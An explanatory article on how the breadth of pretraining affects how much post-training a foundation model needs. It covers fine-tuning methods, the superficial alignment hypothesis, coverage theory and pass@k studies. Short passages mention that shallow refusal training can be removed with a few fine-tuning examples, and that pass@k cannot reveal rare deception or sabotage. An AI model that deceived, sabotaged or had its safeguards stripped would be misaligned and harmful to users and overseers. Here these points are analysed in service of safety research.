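# Broad pretraining and the amount of alignment training a foundation model then needs

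## The stages of training and the choices between them

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains once on a broad body of data and then adapts to many different uses. The best-known ones are language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In pretraining, the network learns facts, languages, programming and much else from trillions of words of text, but it doesn't develop a particular habit of being useful. Post-training then uses far less data to turn the network into an assistant that answers questions, carries out tasks and declines some requests. How much post-training a model needs depends on what it learned in pretraining, so developers need to plan the two together.

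### Making the base model

Pretraining has a single objective, which is to predict the next token. A token is a word or a fragment of one. For a text made of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the network adjusts its parameters $\theta$ (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) to minimise

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The pretraining loss grows whenever the network gives a low probability to the token that came next. Nobody has to label the data. Predicting the next line of a chemistry paper is easier for a network that has learned some chemistry, and most of a model's knowledge comes from being trained to make such predictions.

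*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained six fully open models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, and the team pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens are synthetic, meaning other models generated them.

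Pretraining breadth is the amount and variety of text a model learns from before anyone adapts the model to a purpose. A developer who repeats a corpus, or has a model rephrase it, gets more tokens without necessarily covering more subjects, so a token count alone is an incomplete measure of breadth.

This training produces a base model, which continues text rather than responding to a user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1. Asked to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush and then moves on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Web pages do read like that, so the continuation is not obviously wrong as a prediction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues,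 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, makes the general point that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Many developers now add a stage called midtraining before they treat the base model as finished. The objective is still next-token prediction, but developers select the documents more carefully. The term is used loosely, and it reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, according to *OctoThinker* (2025). *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training whose dataset is smaller than the pretraining dataset and larger than the post-training one. According to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), developers use this stage to improve the quality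 of the data, change the learning-rate schedule (how large a step the network takes at each update) and lengthen the context (the amount of text the model can take in at once).

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA, 2026) gives a practical reason not to put the same material into pretraining. Developers usually pretrain on stretches of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens because short stretches take less compute to process, but a whole software repository or the history of its changes can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The NVIDIA team therefore midtrained one of its Nemotron models on 500 billion tokens of repositories, code changes, build logs and records of AI agents at work. After identical fine-tuning, the midtrained version solved 64.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test built on real software issues, compared with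 60.7% for the version without midtraining.

### Turning it into an assistant

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the plainest part of post-training. A person writes, or another model generates, a prompt $x$ together with the response $y$ that the model ought to give. The network then trains on the same kind of loss as before, counted over the response alone:

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

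This is imitation, and it needs somebody who can produce a good answer. Often it is easier to say which of two answers is better. Preference training works from such comparisons, and its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

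$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a copy of it from before this stage. The KL term measures how much $\pi_\theta$ differs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty is included because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and because without the penalty the model may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

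RLHF is awkward to run, since it keeps several networks in play and has to generate text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that, under a standard statistical model of how people choose, a developer can pursue the same objective with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, takes a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Write $\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the gap between the log-probabilities that the model in training and the earlier copy give to a response $y$. DPO then minimises

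$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each update makes the preferred answer likelier and the rejected one less likely, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

A program can check some answers without human judgement, such as whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with such a program. The model tries a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

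The order of these methods is a convention. Textbooks put them in the order just given, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) followed it in *Olmo 3*, training an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The K2-Horizon team instead took its largest model straight from midtraining into reinforcement learning, trained a separate expert for each of five domains, merged the experts' weights into one model and only then ran SFT to fill the remaining gaps. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes pretraining on 32 to 33 trillion tokens, then SFT and reinforcement learning for each specialist, and then distillation, in which a single student model learns to match the specialists on text the student produces.

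Almost every recipe uses far less data in post-training than before it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens before post-training and then on about 4 billion tokens of SFT, a ratio of nearly 140 to 1.

| Model | Pretraining | Midtraining | SFT | Other post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon*, 375B parameters | 15.1T tokens | 1.9T tokens | 330B tokens | Reinforcement learning in five domains, before SFT |
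| Ettinger and colleagues, Olmo 3 Think 32B | 5.5T tokens | 100B tokens, then 100B with long documents | 2.25M examples | 200,000 preference pairs; about 100,000 reinforcement-learning prompts |
| Tice and colleagues, 6.9B parameters | 500B tokens | 50B tokens | About 4B tokens | 270,000 preference pairs |

The table does not show data efficiency, which is how much a given number of post-training examples improves the behaviour that the developer is training. Developers hope that broad pretraining raises data efficiency, because a model that has already learned what a polite refusal or a worked proof looks like needs fewer examples of either.

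### Four things called alignment

Whether that hope is justified depends a good deal on what "alignment" means, and the literature uses the word for at least four things.

In its most modest sense, alignment is about response format. An aligned model answers the question, stops when it has finished and keeps to a suitable tone. Lambert describes supervised fine-tuning as mostly teaching formatting and the beginnings of instruction-following, and preference training as mostly changing style.

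Safety teams more often use "alignment" to mean refusing harmful requests. The model should decline to help with a weapon or a fraud but still answer innocent questions that use the same words. Users also deliberately try to get around refusals, while they have little reason to try to get around a model's formatting.

Dispositions and values, by contrast, concern what a model does when deception or a grab for resources would serve a goal it has been given or has picked up. It is not obvious that refusal data changes them. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in their SFT mixture dealt mostly with misuse and toxic content, while their tests measured deception and power-seeking. It also matters whose values the model learns. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers,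 and not to "human values" at large.

Task ability, meaning skill at mathematics, coding or translation, can also be loosely counted as alignment, because it involves the same methods and many of the same papers. Ettinger and colleagues used preference training to improve reasoning. They found that further SFT on the outputs of a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, made their model worse, but that pairing those outputs with much poorer ones from a tiny model gave DPO a useful training signal. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, write "adapted" instead of "aligned" so that readers don't mistake their subject for AI safety.

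A single dataset can mix examples that serve different purposes. Of the 2.27 million SFT examples for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, about 72% are mathematics, science and code, 20% are chat and instruction-following, and 4% are safety. No category covers dispositions. Counting the whole dataset as alignment training would therefore mostly count mathematics, science and code examples.

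How much data is enough depends on what the model is being taught. In LIMA, Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta got a passable general assistant from 1,000 examples, roughly 750,000 tokens. Singhal and colleagues needed about 100 billion tokens of SFT before their coding agents' performance came close to levelling off. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 100,000 but do not contradict each other, because the first team was mostly teaching a style of answering and the second a difficult skill.

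### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is also the source of the superficial alignment hypothesis, the best-known claim about what pretraining and alignment each contribute. It holds that what a model knows and can do is "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model only which of the many formats it already knows it should use with people. For a developer with a budget, the most important part is the paper's corollary that a rather small set of examples should be enough if alignment is largely about style.

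Rafailov and colleagues also describe alignment as selection, in which training picks the desired behaviour out of a model's very wide knowledge and abilities. This description alone does not show that a broadly pretrained model needs little alignment training. Selection could still take a great deal of data, particularly if the desired behaviour is rare in the corpus or has to hold up in situations that no example covers.

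The hypothesis's wording is also a problem. Vergara-Browne and colleagues complain that it leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" undefined, so supporters and critics can each interpret it to suit themselves. Critics have taken it to mean that performance on a task should level off after very little fine-tuning, and have called it incomplete after finding tasks where this doesn't happen. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a measurable version: for many hard tasks, a short program can perform well with access to the pretrained model's weights, but no short program can do so without them. This version covers tasks with a score, whereas Zhou and colleagues wrote about formats, and we can infer little from either version about whether a model will deceive someone.

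### Three trade-offs

After a developer has decided which kind of alignment it wants, three conflicts remain. Most of the research on pretraining and post-training is about at least one of the three.

One choice is how to divide compute between pretraining and post-training. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days of pretraining, including midtraining, and about 9 days of post-training, with a cluster of 1,024 GPUs dedicated to the project. Much of the post-training time went to trying different settings, because theory offers less guidance for that stage. The team later continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, and performance was still rising when the compute ran out. This raises the question of whether some of the pretraining time would have been better used for reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*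 (2026) studies this kind of question with small models that solve chess puzzles. In those experiments, the best split depended on both the total compute budget and how success was measured.

Developers must also decide when to use good alignment data, which is scarce. They can mix it into pretraining, save it for midtraining or hold it back until the end. Using it early lets it shape the model while everything else is still forming, but correcting a mistake may require a whole new pretraining run. Data used late is easier to revise, but it is unclear how deeply the model learns from it. Singhal and colleagues faced this choice with their records of agents at work, and kept the highest-quality ones for SFT while using the rest in midtraining. The K2-Horizon team likewise included agent data from the start of midtraining rather than reserving it for post-training.

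The last is that hard training for one purpose can make a model worse at others. Ouyang and colleagues found an early case, an "alignment tax" in which RLHF lowered performance on some standard tests. More recently, long training on extended agent tasks made the smaller K2-Horizon models prone to repeating themselves in loops, and the team had to add a short stage of preference training to fix this. At NVIDIA, very long SFT reduced what the model could later gain from reinforcement learning, and other groups have reported the same effect.

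These conflicts affect one another. To avoid overlong SFT, the NVIDIA team moved much of the learning into midtraining and limited agent records to 10–15% of the mixture so that midtraining would not effectively become SFT. This protects the later reinforcement learning but requires training on hundreds of billions of tokens before post-training begins.

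## Testing what the base model can already do

Broad pretraining can reduce the amount of later training a model needs, because post-training mostly changes how often the model gives a response and seldom has to teach that response from nothing. For example, a base model that has read many question-and-answer threads can already write a good answer to a question about plumbing, but it may instead write a second question, a forum signature or an advertisement. Post-training makes the answer more likely. If the corpus held nothing like the answer, the base model is very unlikely to produce it, and the developer has to supply the missing material some other way.

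The starting point matters a great deal. Suppose a base model gives a good response to a prompt with probability $p$, and attempts are independent. All of $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so a 95% chance of at least one success takes

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

attempts. That comes to 29 at $p = 0.1$, 299 at $p = 0.01$ and about 3,000 at $p = 0.001$. Reinforcement learning depends on these successes, since it can only strengthen what the model happens to produce. With eight attempts per problem, a common setting, the model produces something worth rewarding 57% of the time at $p = 0.1$, 8% of the time at $p = 0.01$ and less than 1% of the time at $p = 0.001$.

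### Coverage, and why the loss is a poor guide to it

Coverage is the probability that a model already gives to good responses before anyone adapts it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this precise by comparing the model $\hat\pi$ with a reference distribution $\pi$, such as the text it was pretrained on:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

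$\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is how often the model gives a response at most $1/N$ of its reference probability, when the prompt and response are drawn from the reference. A low value therefore means good coverage. $N$ is the number of attempts the model gets. A low value is provably necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling to work, where a model writes $N$ responses and a scorer keeps the best one. No such proof exists for reinforcement learning, though many researchers think it also requires some form of coverage.

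Developers usually judge a base model by its cross-entropy loss, but this is an average and can hide how many prompts the model can solve in a given number of attempts. For example, two models could both fall short of a corpus of good answers by an average of 5 natural-log units. The first gives good answers 1/148 of the probability they should have on every prompt. The second matches the corpus on 95 prompts out of 100 and gives good answers practically no probability on the other five. With 50 attempts per prompt, the first model solves about 29% of the prompts and the second solves 95%. With 1,000 attempts, the first solves nearly all of them and the second still solves 95%. The two models have the same loss, but $\mathrm{Cov}_{50}$ correctly ranks the second higher and $\mathrm{Cov}_{1000}$ correctly ranks the first higher.

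The loss is even more misleading for longer responses. Each token adds a little error, so the total loss tends to grow with the length of the response. If we used that loss to forecast how many attempts a model needs, the number would grow exponentially with length. When Chen, Huang and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the excess loss grew in proportion to length, but coverage ended up about the same at every length.

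Their main theorem explains why. For a model that fits $n$ training examples by next-token prediction, and leaving out constants,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{C_{\text{fine}}(n)}{\log N} + C_{\text{coarse}}(N, n).$$

Both terms measure how many meaningfully different models the training has to choose between, $C_{\text{fine}}$ at high resolution and $C_{\text{coarse}}$ at low, and both shrink as $n$ grows. Neither explicitly depends on the length of the response. The proof relies on the logarithm in the loss. Each training example that a model fails to cover adds at least about $\log N$ to its loss, so a model with many such failures can't be the best fit to the data. Coverage can still be good when the expected loss is infinite. For example, suppose a coin lands heads once in 10,000 throws on average. A model trained on 1,000 throws, all tails, will give heads a probability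 of zero. This makes its expected loss infinite, but its coverage fails on only one throw in 10,000.

The theorem is about matching the corpus, so its usefulness for a given task depends on the corpus's breadth. If 10% of the relevant text is correct, a coverage failure of $\varepsilon$ against the corpus can become a failure of $10\varepsilon$ against correct answers. If the corpus contains almost no text relevant to the task, the guarantee is useless.

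Developers can't compute coverage directly for an ordinary base model because nobody knows the true distribution of web text. The experiments are also small, and the theorem assumes that some model in the class fits the data exactly. Still, in the graph experiments coverage sometimes got worse while the loss kept improving, which is a reason not to choose a checkpoint on loss alone. The theory also assumes a reliable scorer. Unit tests can serve as one for code, but no comparable test exists for honesty under pressure.

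### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask how much information a developer has to add to a model before it does a task well. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and model weights $\theta$, they define task complexity as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the score when it has access to the weights.

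No algorithm can compute this minimum, so the team built many programs and used the shortest successful ones as upper bounds. Some programs contain training examples, compressed with the help of the model's own predictions, and fine-tune the model on them. Others contain the weights of a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices trained and added to the model while its original weights stay fixed. The rest leave the weights unchanged and put instructions or examples in the prompt. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of middle length, and adapters among the longest.

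The base models could do a surprising amount with very little adaptation. Without any, they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. A slightly shorter program raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score on BLEU, a standard translation metric, from 22.6 to 34.4.

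The last few points required much larger programs. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best maths score of 58.4% only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 0.6 megabytes for its best maths score and 3 megabytes for its best instruction-following score. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made almost no difference to either model, and scores were higher (82.8% in maths for SmolLM3). The programs still could not replace pretraining. The smaller Olmo's best maths score was 67.6% with pretrained weights and 1.1% with random ones.

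Part of the collapse after post-training may come from practice, because the post-training data of both models included training examples for these same benchmarks. The byte counts measure the finished program and leave out the search that found it, so a 545-byte prompt could be the result of a long, compute-intensive search. The team did not test any task that involves values, but for openly released models they suggest measuring how much access to the weights shortens the shortest program for an unsafe task. A small reduction would be reassuring, because it would mean that releasing the weights does little to make the task easier.

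### Prompting, response-only training and the output layer

The easiest test is to prompt the base model and read its output. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) did this with URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token prompt containing a system message and three worked examples. The answers in these examples are polite and well organised. One declines to help a user who wants to torture a friend for stealing money, sympathises with the user and suggests something better. GPT-4 graded answers to 800 ordinary instructions on a scale of 1 to 5, and ChatGPT graded the safety of answers to 200 harmful ones.

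| Base model | Treatment | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Plain template | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 |
| Llama 2 7B | URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2 7B | Official chat version (RLHF) | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B | URIAL | 4.57 | 4.50 | 4.92 |
| Mistral 7B | Official instruct version (SFT) | 4.36 | 4.29 | 4.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | Plain template | 3.70 | 3.78 | 1.50 |
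| Llama 2 70B | URIAL | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.96 |
| Llama 2 70B | Official chat version (RLHF) | 4.50 | 4.54 | 5.00 |

Averaged over the six qualities the team graded, the weakest base model scored lower when prompted with URIAL than its tuned version did, while the two stronger base models scored higher than theirs. This is consistent with better pretraining leaving less for tuning to do. However, the models and their post-training date from 2023, and even then the prompted models were weak at coding and maths.

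Lin and colleagues also fed the chat model's answers to the base model one token at a time. The base model's first choice matched the chat model's token at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. The disagreements were mostly over words such as "However", "sorry" and "Thank". This is good evidence that the facts in an answer come from pretraining, but weaker evidence that alignment changes little, because at each position the base model was given everything the chat model had written so far. A single "sorry" can turn compliance into refusal, so changing 5% of the tokens can change behavior a lot. The safety grades are for direct requests, and the test didn't give the model a goal that lying would serve.

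In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) fine-tuned base models on the responses from standard instruction datasets, leaving out the instructions. The models still followed instructions. Human raters accepted 84% of the answers from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 90% from the 9-billion-parameter one. The larger model had also seen four times as much pretraining text (8 trillion tokens against 2 trillion), so the comparison can't separate the effect of broader pretraining from that of model size. But on a test that breaks each instruction into separate requirements, Llama 3.1 8B met 69% of them after response-only training, compared with 77% after ordinary training.

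The team then mixed 100 to 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary responses, again without the requests that had prompted them. The models learned to refuse harmful requests at rates close to those of normally trained models, although they needed more refusals to do so. So the base models could already recognise a harmful request, and the refusals mostly taught them how to respond to one. The requests came from fixed lists, and a model that recognises a blunt request might well miss the same request when it is disguised, or give way when a user persists.

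Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, investigated where in the network alignment happens. They froze every layer of a Llama 2 base model except the last, a single matrix that turns the network's internal state into token probabilities. They then trained a correction to that matrix so that the output imitated the chat model, and counted anything the correction could copy as superficial. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the correction reduced the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, from 66% to zero, the same as for the chat model. It raised maths accuracy from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model. Across two model sizes, the correction recovered on average 58% of the chat model's gain in maths and 78% of its gain in truthfulness.

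In one of their examples, the task was to find the total price of some pastries. The base model added up three unit prices and ignored the quantities. With the corrected output layer, it set out the working properly and got all three subtotals right, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to make 894. The chat model got the correct total, 694.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that an output-layer correction is longer and less accurate than their best programs, and that there is no reason to call only this kind of change superficial. That seems right as a criticism of the definition, but the safety result is still useful. Refusals that can be added by changing one matrix may be easy to remove, and Chen, Perin and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as 10 examples compromised a model's refusals. Both models gave zero harmful answers, so the test was also too easy to show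 which of them would resist a determined user for longer.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

For tasks with checkable answers, a developer can estimate coverage by sampling from the model and measuring pass@k, the share of problems it solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. If the model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in maths, coding and visual reasoning.

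With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher, but the base models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On a maths benchmark called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at $k = 128$. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved at least once, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although that check covered only two competition problems. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. In contrast, a model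 distilled from the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every $k$.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls at large $k$ but dispute what follows from it. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it within 256 attempts is already $1-(7/8)^{256}$, which is practically 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the model to a few approaches, which hurts its performance on other problems. In their run, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised accuracy on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more problems that it had solved went unsolved in 256 attempts after training. When the team trained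 only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

The disagreement depends on what it means to say that a base model "can't" solve a problem. A model with a success rate of $p = 0.001$ per attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so the base model may be able to solve some of the newly solvable problems very occasionally. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem, that even random typing produces a correct proof given enough attempts. Sampling can't easily distinguish $p = 0.001$ from $p = 0$, so it is hard to tell which of the two positions is right.

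*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to hold both views. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so the probabilities of success at each step multiply. A model that is 70% reliable per step solves a 30-step problem about once in 44,000 attempts, while one that is 90% reliable solves it about once in 24. Training that produces this improvement may teach the model no new kind of step, yet it makes a practically impossible problem routinely solvable within a realistic number of attempts. Whether to call that a new ability is partly a matter of taste.

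Training can also eliminate rare successes. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the losses will fall mainly on problems the base model solves only occasionally, because training can lock the model into a wrong approach before it samples a correct one. Small models may behave differently. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through 13 checkpoints and found that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. The gain is about three problems out of 128, and their first checkpoint was already 200 steps into reinforcement learning, so the result is weak evidence about the base model.

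The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) sums up the current view as conditional: reinforcement learning sharpens performance where the base model already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its ability. The dispute over new behaviour has limited bearing on planning, because nobody in it expects ordinary RLVR to get far on problems where the base model never produces a correct answer.

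Pass@k is a poor measure of conduct. One success in 256 attempts is useful on a maths problem because a checker can pick it out. With deception or sabotage, what matters is whether the model *ever* does it, so more attempts make failure more likely. By the arithmetic at the start of this section, a model that behaves badly in 1% of cases has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 299 uses. Getting an honest answer from a base model shows only that it can answer honestly, not how often it would choose to when lying was to its advantage.

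### Matching the data to the base model

These measurements help in choosing post-training data. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) treats difficulty as relative to a given base model and identifies the useful problems as those the model solves sometimes but not always.

In *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training*, Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026) explain why SFT and reinforcement learning should need different data. Their model has to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. Pretraining covers some directions of the input space well and others thinly, and post-training has to fill in the thinly covered ones. SFT corrects every step of the model's reasoning, while their stand-in for reinforcement learning scores only the final answer.

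When training scores only the final answer, each reasoning step multiplies the remaining error by a factor $\rho$, roughly the new task's demand in some direction divided by how much pretraining covered that direction. If $\rho$ is below 1, the error shrinks and training is stable. At $\rho = 2$, eight steps multiply the error by 256, and only tiny updates are safe. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on tasks that pretraining has partly covered, and it needs a lot of data. SFT can work in unfamiliar directions, but its examples also disturb what the model learned in pretraining, so a small set of hard examples works best and adding more eventually hurts. Balanced pretraining helps both methods because it leaves fewer directions poorly covered.

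A 9.5-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on this task showed the same pattern. But the model is very small, the problem is artificial, and the paper's version of reinforcement learning involves no sampling. The advice to keep SFT small also seems to conflict with results from NVIDIA's coding agents, which kept improving with up to about 100 billion tokens of SFT. Perhaps "small" should be judged relative to how much of the skill the base model lacks.

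Before training, a developer can sample the base model on each candidate problem and sort the problems by how often it solves them. Those it sometimes solves suit reinforcement learning, those it never solves call for demonstrations, a stronger teacher or more midtraining, and those it always solves can be dropped. The sorting depends on the prompt, because a better prompt can improve the model's answers. URIAL raised the helpfulness score of Llama 2 7B by more than a point without changing its weights, so a developer who samples with a careless prompt will put many problems in the wrong group.

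## How many examples teach a model to follow instructions and reason

After testing the base model, a developer has to decide how many examples to collect. Published studies have used anywhere from a single maths problem to about 60,000 recorded coding sessions. The range is this wide mainly because the teams trained different behaviours, started from different models and measured success in different ways.

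### A thousand examples for a general assistant

To build LIMA, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter base version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. Most came from websites: 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum. The team took 50 more from a collection of language tasks and wrote the other 200 itself. It dropped Stack Exchange answers that were written in the first person or were shorter than 1,200 characters. It wanted the prompts to be as varied as possible and every response to sound like the same helpful assistant.

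Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems as they stood in April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's 57% of the time. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. The team read 50 of LIMA's answers and rated 25 excellent, 19 adequate and 6 failures.

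To find out why so little data was enough, Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the models' helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point. Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers worked better than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. Using up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples made no difference. The researchers concluded that varied prompts and good responses matter more than quantity.

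The team acknowledges that the two websites differ in more than variety, but the grading scale is a bigger problem. Under its instructions, ChatGPT could give a 6 only to answers with headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and a 5 meant a very helpful answer with poor structure. A model can learn to write lists from very few examples, so a grade based partly on formatting could level off while other abilities were still improving.

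Adding a few examples helped a great deal where the dataset had a gap. All 1,000 examples were single exchanges, and in 6 of 10 test conversations LIMA stopped following the user's requests within three turns. Retraining it with 30 added dialogues raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Adding six examples with unusual formatting demands similarly improved structured writing. LIMA could then write a marketing plan under the requested headings, although its examples included no marketing plans. These tests are small, but such large improvements suggest that the base model already had both abilities and needed only a few examples to use them reliably.

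All of this depends on people and models judging which answer is better. Someone comparing two long answers can easily see which is better organised, but may miss a factual error or a miscalculation.

### Style needs less data than accuracy

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) showed in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that preference judgements can be misleading. They fine-tuned one copy of the Llama 3 8B base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to GSM8K's maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, given the LIMA team's judging instructions, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o's preferences did agree with accuracy on questions that combine two facts.

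The team also sorted the models' wrong answers by type. The models had to answer in a specific format, with a chain of sub-questions and their answers followed by a marker and the final result. Format errors mostly levelled off after about 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the training set grew to its full 7,500.

Across maths, coding, two-fact questions and instruction-following, a power law fitted the scores well:

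$$P = a\,D^{1/b}.$$

Here $P$ is the score in per cent, $D$ is the number of training examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model and task. A larger $b$ means that extra data helps less. For maths, the fitted constants are $a = 18.18$ and $b = 7.28$ for Llama 3 8B, and $a = 32.07$ and $b = 9.07$ for the 70-billion-parameter version, which gives these scores:

| Training examples | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
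|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 69% |
| 7,500 | 62% | 86% |

By these curves, the larger model does as well with 100 examples as the smaller one does with about 2,500. Doubling the data raises the smaller model's score by a tenth of its current value, or about 5 points at 1,000 examples. Coding improved much more slowly, by about 3% of its value per doubling. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since the smaller model's maths score would pass 100% at about 245,000 examples.

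The two studies are compatible. LIMA's examples taught the model what an assistant's answer looks like, and its tests mostly measured that. Raghavendra and colleagues measured whether the answer was right, which took far more data to improve. In a later summary of more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs, Raghavendra describes the same sequence. A little SFT gives the model a step-by-step style of reasoning. More SFT makes the reasoning more accurate, but the gains become small compared with the cost of preparing the data.

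Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that post-training adds abilities the base model lacked. But they scored one answer per question, so without a pass@k comparison with the base model, their results can't establish whether those abilities are new.

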